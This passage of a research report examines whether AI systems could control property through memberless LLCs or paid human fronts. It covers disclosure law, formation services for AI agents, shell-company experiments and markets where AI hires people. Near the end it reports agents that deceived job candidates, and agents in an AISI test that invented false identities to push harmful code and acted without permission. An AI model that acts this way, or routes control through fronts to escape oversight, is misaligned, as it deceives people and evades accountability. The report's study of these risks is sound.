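An LLC's power to own property comes from state company law and does not depend on a tax number or a bank account. Ruth's company can own the copyright in its program, its web address and its servers without either. Paying for things is harder, and cryptocurrency is the main asset the company could both hold and spend without a bank.

Commercial wallets for AI agents now exist. White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, quotes a report by the news site The Block that the exchange Coinbase would let AI agents "independently hold funds, send payments, trade tokens, earn yield". Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* dates these wallets to February 2026 and reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in March that agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail the identity checks.

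A wallet lets the program spend coins, but a blockchain records only which key controls them, not which company owns them. The LLC would need another record to prove ownership.

A company that converts cryptocurrency into dollars faces identity checks again, because federal anti-money-laundering law requires exchanges that do this for American customers to identify them. The company would need dollars to pay Delaware and federal taxes. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins held in other people's wallets, so a company that kept its savings in those coins would depend on a firm that answers to regulators.

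Bayern's storage program could therefore operate for a long time if its customers and suppliers both used bitcoin, as he assumed in 2014. But it could deal only with people and businesses that accept bitcoin, so it could not easily pay an ordinary landlord, let alone buy a house with a mortgage.

### Disclosure of owners in the United States

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was the federal law most likely to expose a company without human owners or controllers. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, meaning the individuals who owned at least 25 per cent of the company or had substantial control over it. Ruth's company would have had nobody to name. LoPucki had thought such disclosure was probably the best way to detect algorithmic entities.

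The requirement barely took effect. The deadline for companies was 1 January 2025, but courts blocked the law, revived it and blocked it again within a few weeks that winter, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. A court restored it in February 2025. In March the Treasury said it would not enforce penalties against American companies and then exempted them through an interim rule.

The Treasury Department made the exemption permanent with a final rule, announced on 11 August 2026 in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* and effective three days later. American companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN, and foreign companies that register in the United States report only their foreign owners. FinCEN also plans to delete what Americans have already reported, and intends to finish by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge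 FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. By their count, reported in Land Line, more than 32 million companies had to report under the original law and fewer than 30,000 do now. They argue that Congress never authorised an exemption for over 99.9 per cent of the companies it meant to cover. They also say a foreign company can avoid the remaining requirements by setting up an American subsidiary. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the exemption remains in force while the case continues, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

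In November two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, brought a separate case over roughly 15 million records. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*, they argue that the information must be collected early because police "cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny". The Treasury calls the exemption "a victory for common sense" and says it spares millions of law-abiding owners a burden without harming national security.

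The prosecutors' argument was about drug cartels and wage theft, but it applies at least as well to a memberless LLC. Such a company would look like any other on the register, so nobody would have a reason to investigate it until something went wrong. If the states win, the duty to report could return. A memberless company would then have to state that no human controlled it, give a false name or break the law by not reporting.

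For now, the IRS and banks are the main institutions to which an American LLC must identify a human who controls it. Neither publishes this information, so a customer of the storage service could not look up who was in charge.

### Disclosure in Britain and elsewhere

Since 18 November 2025, new company directors in Britain have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the company register, or through an authorised agent. The requirement also applies to "people with significant control", generally individuals with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. Existing directors had to comply over the following year.

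If Ruth formed a British storage company with Colin as its only director and Alder as its only shareholder, Colin would have to verify his identity. This check makes a false name much harder to use, but it doesn't require Colin to prove that he makes the company's decisions. The lack of a human owner would not necessarily stop the registration either, because a British company can declare that it has no person with significant control. The declaration suits companies whose shares are spread among many people, but its wording would also fit a company whose chain of owners ended in companies that own one another.

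An article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, says "humanless companies" may already exist without anyone checking. It cites the 2025 Financial Secrecy Index, which found public registers of beneficial owners in only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions it covered. The lack of public registers would make such a company hard to find, but it is not evidence that one exists.

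### Formation services for AI agents

Several businesses now let an AI agent do the paperwork of forming a company. Their instructions still include steps for a human, although their advertising suggests that no human is involved.

Naive, which sells a company-formation service, complains in *Introducing /formation* that older services all need a human founder in the process. Its own service starts with an identity check, which every founder must pass before anything is filed. The AI agent then submits the company's name, state and line of business, a person pays a $249 fee, and a partner firm files the papers and applies for the tax number.

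According to Naive, its check satisfies state filing rules and FinCEN's ownership rules. American states generally do not verify a member's identity, and American companies have not had to report their owners to FinCEN since March 2025. The check is therefore stricter than company formation law requires. It still makes commercial sense because customers want a tax number and a bank account, both of which require a human.

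Meow, a company that offers business accounts, has gone further in automating the process. Its earlier *The One-Prompt Business* said that fully automated formation "doesn't exist yet" and that an agent could handle about 80 per cent of the thinking. On 28 May 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that an agent could form a company in any US state and open its account in one conversation.

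Meow still verifies a human beneficial owner, who enters a social security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* calls this the one step that needs a human "by design, not by limitation". A founder recounts in Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* that the AI model Claude then filed the certificate in Delaware and applied for the tax number without further prompts. By default the agent cannot move money on its own, and the owner sets daily and per-payment limits.

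Patibanda-Sanchez's doubts and Meow's claims are compatible, because the agent does almost all the work but a human is the founder. The result is legally an ordinary company, like the one in which Ruth stays on as member. With these services, the work of registering companies no longer limits how many one person can have. Arvanaghi suggests a separate LLC for every agent, and Naive recommends a "fleet" of them.

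### Manfred's company

In May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, said that its agent Manfred had formed its own company, Aineko LLC in Ohio, and obtained a tax number for it. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told the news site CoinDesk that, as far as the company knew, Manfred was the first AI agent to start and complete the formation of its own corporation. ClawBank also reported a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

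Much of the coverage repeats ClawBank's account. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) attributes the claim to ClawBank. *Por primera vez dos agentes de IA negociaron, firmaron y ejecutaron*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, relies on CoinDesk and Conder. Neither article cites a state filing. No published source appears to name the LLC's member, the responsible party on its tax application or the person whose identity the bank checked.

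The most detailed discussion is *Manfred Has an EIN* by BlockEden.xyz, a firm that sells blockchain services. Based on ClawBank's announcement and the news reports that followed, it says that no human signed the founding documents and that Manfred completed the IRS's online form and received an EIN within seconds. It also points out that the IRS requires a human responsible party, and infers that either ClawBank named Conder or another human, in which case Manfred was not officially in control, or the application was inaccurate.

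The IRS rules support the simpler explanation. The agency's online application works only if the principal officer or owner has a valid taxpayer number, and the responsible party must be an individual. If the LLC really received its own number within seconds, a person's details were probably on the form. Rentier Digital says, without giving a source, that Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor" and would be liable for its debts, which would also mean that the company relied on a human.

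The Ohio filing might not show who the company's members are, since Ohio requires an LLC to name an agent for court papers but not its members. The tax application and the bank's records would be more informative, but neither is public. ClawBank has said that the company operates within existing American frameworks and that ownership and tax rules still apply.

If Conder or anyone else is the member, Manfred's company shows, at most, that software can fill in the forms for an ordinary LLC, something Meow was advertising by the end of the same month. BlockEden.xyz itself compares it to a company with a single owner and a robotic operator. The company would test Bayern's theory only if the member resigned and the company kept its account afterwards.

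In February 2026 a cryptocurrency community similarly claimed that an agent ran a "fully onchain company". Sci-Tech Today's *AI Agent Spins Up Fully Onchain Company in TIBBIR* relies on a social media post and mentions no registration with any state. Without registration, the "company" is a set of programs and a wallet, and could not own anything or sue in its own name.

In June, ClawBank and a firm called Shodai said that two incorporated agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* explains that the document was meant to work both as a legal text and as executable code. If both companies exist, the contract is legally ordinary, since a company can contract through software, as Ruth's can. Conder denied that it was a scripted demonstration. He said in La Nación that he had started by giving the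 agents a single objective, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

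## Why closing the gap might lead AI systems to human fronts

If Conder or someone else is the member of Manfred's company, a ban on memberless LLCs would not affect it. Any legislature that wants to forbid companies without humans faces this problem, because people who want software to control property might pay someone to be the owner on paper.

### The displacement argument

The argument that a ban would have this effect can be set out as follows:

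1. Some AI systems, or people acting for them, want an AI system to control assets.
2. A memberless company and a human front can each provide that control.
3. The law can close off memberless companies more easily than it can stop people from acting as fronts.
4. Those who would have used a memberless company want the control enough to accept a front instead.
5. Therefore, closing off memberless companies moves their users to human fronts.

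The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the conclusion depends on it, because someone who loses her preferred method may give up.

No scholar appears to have published the whole argument, so this list reconstructs it from claims that several people made for other purposes. Bayern comes closest, though he did not predict that a ban would produce more fronts. He ended his 2019 essay by saying that "we probably could not prevent this structure from arising even if we wanted to", and LoPucki quotes his earlier claim that software can already do a great deal in law "with a single willing collaborator". Bayern made these points to show that courts would struggle to stop software from controlling companies, and that memberless companies would add little risk.

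LoPucki describes a similar effect with a different cause. If companies had to disclose their beneficial owners, a company run by an algorithm might falsely name a human. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also expect a ban to displace AI-run businesses, but to foreign countries and anonymous systems rather than to human fronts.

### What Colin could do to the program

Suppose Ruth makes Colin the only member of the storage company and pays him a yearly fee to leave the program alone. By default he could still dissolve the company, replace the program with a competitor's, or pay himself the savings. Even if Ruth called it theft, taking the savings could legally be an ordinary payment of profits to the company's owner, provided that he left enough for the creditors.

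The storage program could not take Colin to court. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that the law treats robots as property, without the legal status to sue or be sued. The program is one of the company's assets, so Colin could sell it. The company can sue, but Colin decides whether it does.

Ruth could sue Colin if he broke a contract with her. But she would have to come forward, and a court might refuse to enforce a contract whose purpose was to mislead a bank or the tax authorities. If she had died or wanted to stay hidden, Colin would have little to fear.

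She could make Colin's betrayal harder in advance. The operating agreement could require an outsider's approval for any amendment, so the company's only member could not change it alone. The company could also keep its savings in cryptocurrency and give only the program the key. Colin would then control the company but could not spend those savings, although he could still cancel the program's servers. Dollars in a bank account would be more exposed, because the bank takes instructions from Colin.

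Businesses that supply nominee directors usually deal with this problem by contract. LoPucki reports that these contracts typically require the nominee to follow instructions from an authorised person, and one sample contract requires the nominee to resign within seven days of a written request. The client is a legal person who can enforce the contract, and usually controls the shares as well. Unlike a program, a memberless company could sign such a contract. It could make Colin the director of a subsidiary, dismiss him if he disobeyed, and sue him if he took the money.

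Memberless companies and fronts can therefore be used together as well as in place of each other. A ban on memberless companies would also remove the legal person best able to keep a front loyal. This counts against the displacement argument, because fronts would become less dependable just when more people needed them.

Another risk is that the front dies or goes bankrupt. Colin's executor or bankruptcy trustee might then take over the company without having promised Ruth anything. A memberless company has no owner who can die, and the threats to it come from state officials, creditors, and judges who read the statute as Scherer does.

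### What the authorities could do to Colin

The police can question Colin, customers can sue him for his own carelessness, and prosecutors can charge him with any crime he knowingly helps to commit. He can also tell investigators who hired him, hand over passwords and close the bank account. If the company had no members, investigators could seize its servers and obtain its bank records, but there might be nobody inside it to question. LoPucki adds that friends, relatives and colleagues can put pressure on a human controller whose conduct is lawful but abhorrent.

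A front can also lead investigators to the person giving him orders. British law treats someone as a "shadow director" if a company's directors habitually follow their instructions. If Colin were the director of a British company and Ruth were secretly instructing him, the authorities could treat her as a shadow director. They could not treat the program as one, because a shadow director has to be a person.

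On LoPucki's reasoning, a ban that pushed users towards fronts would still do some good, because it would put a human within reach of the law. Even if the displacement argument is correct, anyone using it to oppose a ban also needs to show that a company with a front is harder to find or control than one with no members.

That is doubtful at present, because a Delaware LLC does not have to name its members publicly, whether or not it has any. It would be more plausible if the alternative to a ban were a register of memberless companies, along the lines of Bayern's suggestion that states allow them for a yearly fee. A ban could then replace companies the state knew about with companies that only appeared to have a human in charge.

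### Knowing fronts, deceived fronts and passive owners

A knowing front understands that a program runs the company and has agreed not to interfere. If Colin names himself as the responsible party on the tax application, he claims practical control that he has promised not to use. Applicants sign that form under penalties of perjury, so he has a reason to confess early in return for leniency. He also knows that the program cannot sue him, which makes taking the company's money more tempting.

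If Colin were a deceived front, he might think that he worked for a businesswoman abroad who preferred email. He would then probably not be guilty of fraud, because he would not know that his statements were false. He could tell investigators little beyond an email address and the source of his fees. He might also be more loyal than a knowing front, since he would expect a real client to sue him if he betrayed her. But the deception would have to last, and LoPucki doubts that a fake human identity could last.

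A passive owner does not have to deceive anyone. If Colin had bought the storage company from Ruth, kept its profits and let the program run it because that worked well, he could truthfully tell the bank and the IRS that he was in control. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a householder who behaves in much the same way, declining to look at the technical details.

Passive ownership may be the easiest way for an AI system to gain practical control of assets, because it needs no secret agreement, but it lasts only while the owner is content. Most bans on memberless companies would not cover it. A bank or tax office would also find it hard to tell the three situations apart using a form, because Colin's name would appear in the same place each time.

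### Breaking the rules without anyone noticing

Bayern also considers what would happen if courts refused to recognise memberless companies and organisers carried on anyway. Because operating agreements are private, an opponent would have to discover that a company had no real members and then prove it. Bayern adds that the people behind the company could rewrite its agreement once a dispute began, or lie about how it was run. More simply, they could give a false name for the member from the start.

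This weakens the third premise, because some people might use memberless companies despite a ban and never hire a front.

Bayern's point is strongest for a company that deals only in cryptocurrency and has shown nobody its documents. He accepts that each document an organiser discloses limits what she can claim later. A company with a bank account has already told the bank who owns and manages it, and a new agreement that contradicted this would be evidence against the company. Somebody also needs the authority to rewrite the agreement. Once Ruth has left and the company has no members, nobody has that authority unless the agreement gives it to the program or to an outsider.

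A false name has similar limits. Delaware's filing office would accept it, but an invented person cannot send an online bank a selfie with a driving licence. An organiser who wants a bank account generally needs a real human, who can talk to the police or keep the money.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

Which method is cheaper depends partly on how much the company owns. The figures below are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates of real fees or risks. They leave out costs that both methods share, such as the registered agent's fee.

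- **Human front:** Setup costs $1,000, or $100 a year spread over ten years. Colin's fee is $900 a year, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that he takes everything.
- **Memberless company:** Legal drafting costs $25,000, or $2,500 a year over ten years. A lawyer on retainer costs $1,500 a year, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the authorities or a court dissolve the company and the program loses all the assets.

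If the company holds assets worth *A*, the expected yearly cost is $1,000 + 0.05*A* with a front and $4,000 + 0.02*A* without members. These are equal when *A* is $100,000. The front is cheaper below that amount because he costs little to hire, but above it the memberless company is cheaper because its lower risk of losing the assets outweighs its higher fees.

Now suppose the state bans memberless companies and enforces the ban well enough to raise the yearly chance of dissolution to 30 per cent.

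| Assets | Yearly cost with a front | Memberless company before the ban | Memberless company after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,400 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $34,000 |
| $1 million | $51,000 | $24,000 | $304,000 |

After the ban, the front is the cheapest method for companies of every size. Nothing changes for a company with $20,000, because its founder would have chosen a front anyway. For one with $1 million, the cheapest method now costs $51,000 a year instead of $24,000. If Ruth valued the program's control at $80,000 a year, she would hire Colin, as the displacement argument predicts. If she valued it at $40,000, the ban would deter her from going ahead.

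If a weaker ban raised the chance of dissolution only to 4 per cent, the two methods would cost the same for a company with $300,000. Only companies with between $100,000 and $300,000 would have a reason to switch to a front. Larger ones would save money by breaking the law, the outcome Bayern's remarks about defiance suggest.

The result also depends heavily on how loyal fronts are. If the yearly chance of theft were 1 per cent, a front would be cheaper at every company size even before the ban, so the ban would displace nobody. If it were 20 per cent, a front for the $1 million company would cost $201,000 a year, and the ban would deter Ruth unless the program's control was worth at least that much to her.

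The chance of theft probably rises with the amount at stake. Suppose it is 1 per cent for a front who controls $20,000 and 20 per cent for one who controls $1 million. A founder could then divide the $1 million among 50 companies, each with a different front. Each company would cost $1,200 a year, for a total of $60,000, which is far less than $201,000. But LoPucki points out that recruiting people takes time and that each is hard to assess. Each additional front also adds to the risk that someone will go to the police, which these figures don't include. Using one front for all 50 companies would be simpler, but Colin would again control the whole $1 million, and LoPucki notes that a court might treat companies under one person's control as a single business.

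The calculation makes two other simplifications. It covers only one year in which the company still has its assets, but the risks add up over time. Over ten years, with these figures, a front would have about a 60 per cent chance of staying loyal, and a memberless company would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving if there were no ban. The calculation also treats every loss as total. In practice, a dissolved company would pay its debts first and might return something to Ruth or her heirs, and Colin might take only part of the savings.

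### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is plausible for people, given the motives LoPucki lists, which range from escaping blame to curiosity. For AI systems, the premise rests on a forecast by Arbel and colleagues about systems more capable than a program that sets storage prices.

The second premise is weaker because founders want different things. A criminal who needs a bank account may be satisfied with a front. The wealthy founder who wants to preserve an archive forever is not, because she chose software to avoid relying on future trustees, and a front like Colin is less accountable than a trustee. Someone who wants to test whether a company can exist without humans gains nothing by adding one. A ban would probably deter the last two founders or lead them to use a supervised foundation.

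The two methods also overlap more than the argument implies. The IRS and banks ask for a human in control, so some memberless companies would need a human front even without a ban.

The third premise holds for drafting a law, because a short amendment could make the ninety-day rule mandatory, whereas a rule against passive owners could also catch ordinary automated businesses. The difference is smaller for enforcement, because officials would struggle to find both companies without members and companies with passive owners.

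The fourth premise depends on facts that nobody seems to have measured, such as what fronts charge and how often they steal. If fronts were cheap and loyal, people would already choose them, so a ban on memberless companies would change little. If fronts were expensive or disloyal, a ban would mostly deter people. It would move many users to fronts only if fronts were affordable but somewhat worse than memberless companies.

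For the argument to matter now, memberless companies must also be in use, but no public record appears to confirm that anyone has one. If nobody does, a ban could affect only future founders, and they might have preferred a human front from the start.

Both methods also need a human at the beginning, so Bayern doubts that the difference between them matters much. In his 2019 blog post, he wrote that one cooperating person is enough to authorise software to run a company, and that this person's formal power to change the agreement "doesn't seem to make much of a difference". In his essay of the same year, he treated this power as more of a problem, calling an arrangement that relies on the founder's continued cooperation "fragile".

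The two statements are compatible because they concern different questions. A customer of the storage service would notice no difference on the day Ruth resigned, and a judge might find it hard to explain why the law should treat the company differently. Twenty years later, the difference could be large. The program would have needed Ruth's cooperation only once, whereas Colin would have had to resist the temptation to take the growing savings every day since. If Bayern is right about the statutes, a memberless company could also form more companies without asking another human, while a program that depended on Colin would need his signature or a new recruit each time.

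## Evidence on whether tighter ownership rules lead to human fronts

No researcher appears to have tested whether a ban on memberless companies would lead people to hire fronts like Colin. A test would be difficult because nobody has confirmed that a memberless company is in use. The nearest evidence is how people who wanted to hide their control of a company reacted when the rules changed. Recent cases also give some idea of whether AI systems can recruit and direct people, which a program would have to do if it needed a front and had no founder to find one.

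### How easily clients can get an untraceable company

Under the Financial Action Task Force's standards, businesses that form companies are supposed to check who their clients are. Around 2011 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they did. Sharman recounts in *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014) that they posed as 21 invented people and asked these businesses to form companies for them.

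Each invented client was a consultant who wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs private. He emailed a formation business to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers varied his nationality and other details so that some clients looked riskier than others. They wrote to each business twice, at least three months apart. They counted a business as complying with the rule if it asked for government-issued photo identification, and as fully complying if it asked for an authenticated copy.

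*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports these results together with those of a second round in 2020 and 2021. The first round covered 3,773 businesses, nearly half of them American, which the team found through internet searches because no official list exists. The table shows the businesses' responses as a share of all approaches. The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

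| Response | First round (7,146 approaches) | Second round (about 5,400 approaches) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for authenticated identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for identification, but not an authenticated copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Among the businesses that replied in the first round, 22 per cent asked for no identification.

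Companies were easier to obtain without identification in rich countries than in the offshore financial centres usually accused of selling secrecy. Findley and colleagues calculated that a client would have to approach, on average, about 10 businesses in the mostly rich countries of the OECD before one offered a company without asking for identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American businesses ignored 78 per cent of approaches, but more than 40 per cent of those that replied wanted no identification. They single out businesses in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada as especially relaxed.

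*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports the same ranking for 1,639 firms in 176 countries. An earlier article by Findley, Nielson and Sharman covers 1,264 firms in 182 countries. These publications share most of their authors and use the same basic method, so they do not independently confirm one another.

The businesses took little notice of how risky a client looked. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) found in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that emails offering to pay extra made businesses less likely to follow the rule. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall, though Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens responded to it.

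The second round showed no sign that a decade of new rules had made untraceable companies harder to get. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative, because they searched more thoroughly the second time and many of the businesses were different. When they compared the first round with a database of national laws, they found that businesses in countries with stricter laws complied more often, but strictness accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries.

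The experiment bears on the displacement argument because it suggests that some people who want to hide behind a company can get one without a front. A program can easily write ten emails. If Ruth's program could obtain a company this way, a ban on memberless LLCs might lead to the outcome Bayern expected, in which organisers ignore the law and nobody notices.

But the researchers counted offers, not completed purchases, and a company is less useful without a bank account. In the second round they also asked for corporate bank accounts. Including those approaches lowers the share that met with no request for identification to 4 or 7.3 per cent (the paper gives both figures). This fits the pattern in the United States, where the bank asks for more than the filing office does. A front would therefore be most useful for dealing with the bank.

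The experiment also cannot show what real clients do after a business turns them away, because its clients were invented. A real client might hire a front, try another business or give up.

### What happened to Scottish limited partnerships

A British reform in 2017 comes closer to a test because actual users of the affected partnerships had to react to it. Since 6 April 2016, British companies have had to record the people with significant control over them. The government extended this rule to Scottish limited partnerships from 24 July 2017, as the solicitor Nicol (2017) explains. A Scottish limited partnership is a legal person, so it can own property in its own name. Agents marketed the form abroad as a "zero-tax offshore company", and The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, had spent two and a half years documenting its use by organised crime.

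The government announced the change on 23 June 2017, a month before it took effect. English limited partnerships remained outside the rule. Scottish Financial News' *Number of Scottish business entities used for tax avoidance and crime collapses* gives weekly registrations for both:

| Week | Scottish limited partnerships | English limited partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Same week in July 2016 | 131 | Not given |
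| Announcement, June 2017 | 116 | 13 |
| Rule takes effect, July 2017 | 7 | 64 |

Between the two weeks in 2017, registrations of Scottish partnerships fell by 109 and registrations of English partnerships rose by 51. If every additional English partnership replaced a Scottish one, a little under half of the lost registrations moved to the English form, which the rule did not cover. This is a rough estimate from single weeks, and nobody traced whether individual founders switched.

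The English limited partnership was an inferior substitute because it is not a legal person and its partners have to hold its property. Founders apparently accepted this to avoid naming a controller. They did not need a front because the English form did not require them to name anyone.

The missing founders may have stopped, gone abroad or chosen another British form. We cannot tell which from the British register, because it does not record what people do in other countries. Founders had little reason to rush to register before the deadline, since existing partnerships also had to comply by early August. But newspaper coverage and police interest could have deterred some founders even without the new rule.

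The fall was also partly temporary. According to The Herald, founders registered only 60 Scottish partnerships in August 2017, but registrations then slowly recovered and totalled 634 over the first six months. That is about 24 a week, roughly a fifth of the rate before the rule. The newspaper regarded 145 of these as ordinary business, because they had the address of a British law firm or appeared to be one-off registrations by Scottish residents. That leaves 489, so the rule did not drive away everyone it was aimed at.

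*Scottish Limited Partnerships* (2018), by Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public records, counted 2,823 registrations in 2017, well below the number for 2016. Combined with The Herald's count, this means founders registered at least three-quarters of the 2017 partnerships before the rule took effect, so the annual figure understates how sharply registrations dropped afterwards.

### Whether the remaining partnerships used nominees

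Founders who kept using Scottish partnerships could name the real controller, name somebody else or ignore the rule. Many ignored it at first. According to Scottish Financial News' *Secrecy still shrouds many Scottish firms*, the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK found that 35 per cent of Scottish limited partnerships had not met the ownership requirements.

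Formal compliance later looked much better. A minister, Kevin Hollinrake, told Parliament that 201 of the 8,204 partnerships that the registrar considered active in October 2022, about 2 per cent, had no information about a controller (Parallel Parliament's *Scottish Limited Partnerships* (2022)). This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it leaves out inactive partnerships. The register had 33,579 Scottish partnerships in February 2019, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, but that total includes inactive ones, so the drop to 8,204 does not show that three-quarters had closed by 2022.

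A name on the register might belong to the real controller, a paid nominee or an invented person. Findley and colleagues point out that entries were not verified, and that one named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Anyone willing to lie could invent a controller for nothing, so there was little reason to pay for a human front. Graham Barrow, a specialist in financial crime, told The Ferret that people abroad were still forming many partnerships with "highly opaque ownership", but it is unclear from this how many used nominees.

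The 2017 reform is therefore good evidence that a disclosure rule can change which legal form people choose, but not that it leads them to use fronts. Britain's newer identity checks are a better test because an invented person cannot pass them. A researcher could count how often the same person appears as director or controller of unrelated companies before and after the checks began in November 2025. A sharp rise would suggest that founders were turning to professional fronts.

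An American ban could have a similar effect. If Iowa required every LLC to have a member, Ruth could try another state or legal form, such as Wyoming's nonprofit association, before she hired Colin. A ban on one form in one state would probably move founders to other forms and states first. They would have more reason to use fronts if legislatures closed those routes too.

### Markets where software can hire people

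LoPucki expected programs to hire people to appear on their behalf. RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents do something similar, opened in February 2026. The agents can search for workers, post tasks and arrange payment without using the pages designed for human visitors. The site soon claimed more than half a million registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. People can use these channels too, so this does not prove that an AI agent had decided to post the listings. Some posting patterns did look automatic. One account posted 20 listings, typically less than half a minute apart.

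The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and has some inconsistencies. It states that workers had wholly or partly filled 97.4 per cent of the listings, but its table shows that fewer than 1 per cent of the available places had a worker. The low figure matters more for human fronts because it suggests that the site had many applicants but few completed hires. One author did a small task as part of an application, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

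The site also labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all those that came through software channels. A worker could therefore take instructions from a program without knowing it, as a deceived front would.

Four of the listings were for someone to stand in for another person's professional identity, which is the closest match to a human front. The median pay offered was $60 an hour. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute such listings to dishonest humans rather than AI agents. They do not report that anyone took the jobs. Standing in for someone at work also differs from being the legal owner of a company for years.

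A later study of the site, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found 779 listings that offered a real task on 31 May. The market's own data attributed 72 of them, about 9 per cent, to an agent or bot, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. The February figure of 33 per cent was based on how listings arrived and the May figure on how the markets labelled the posters, so the drop does not show that agents were leaving. Users or the markets supply the labels, and YeckehZaare warns that the labels do not establish that an AI acted independently.

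The listings in the agent group were mostly for errands and other physical tasks, and 42 per cent were for research fieldwork. Across all 779 listings, 31 per cent required workers to prove who they were, so unidentified posters commonly asked workers for identification. A person acting as a company's front would have to accept the same imbalance. The study covers only what posters requested, not whether workers agreed or did the work.

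*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat the early measurements on other sites and over a longer period. That may be difficult for now, as YeckehZaare found few listings on two rival markets. In May, the first had one listing and the second had none. In August, the first had no open listings and the second had four.

So there is good evidence that people will apply for work on a site advertised as a place where AI hires humans, but little evidence that AI agents are hiring many of them. Neither study reports an agent recruiting someone to own or manage a company.

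### AI managers in companies that humans own

The San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna is a fuller example of an AI system directing people over several months. SFist (2026) reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card and a $100,000 budget. Luna opened the shop but failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

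*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager. The lead agent there advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by telephone and offered them the job. *When Your Boss Is a Bot* (The Northern Voices) notes that an ordinary Swedish company, Vectorview AB, operates the café.

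Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also says that Luna lied and monitored workers. But software wrote that entry from press reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

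The first dismissal showed how much control the humans kept. Luna had spent months giving a worker warnings and extra training, and recommended dismissal only after someone reminded it of its own rules. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*). Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

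Almost all of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, which describes its mission as building organisations that run without humans and benefits from the publicity. The legal arrangements are less open to exaggeration, since a landlord and employees need a real company to deal with. These arrangements resemble passive ownership, in that Andon Labs owns the business openly, lets the AI system make most decisions and can take over at any time. It did not need a memberless company or a secret front.

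This supports the view that passive ownership is the easiest way to give an AI system practical control of assets. It does not show how an owner would behave if the AI system made decisions against the owner's interests. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said at a conference in June 2026 that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. However, Petersson's company has kept the lease, the employment contracts and the power to end the experiment.

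### AI agents that invented people

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had tried to deceive a stranger. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

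In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a project volunteer to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused real harm.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It adds that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products.

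AISI does not sell these models, and it reported failures in its own monitoring, so the suspicion that this was a stunt is fairly weak. Still, the account comes from the organisation that ran the tests. AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

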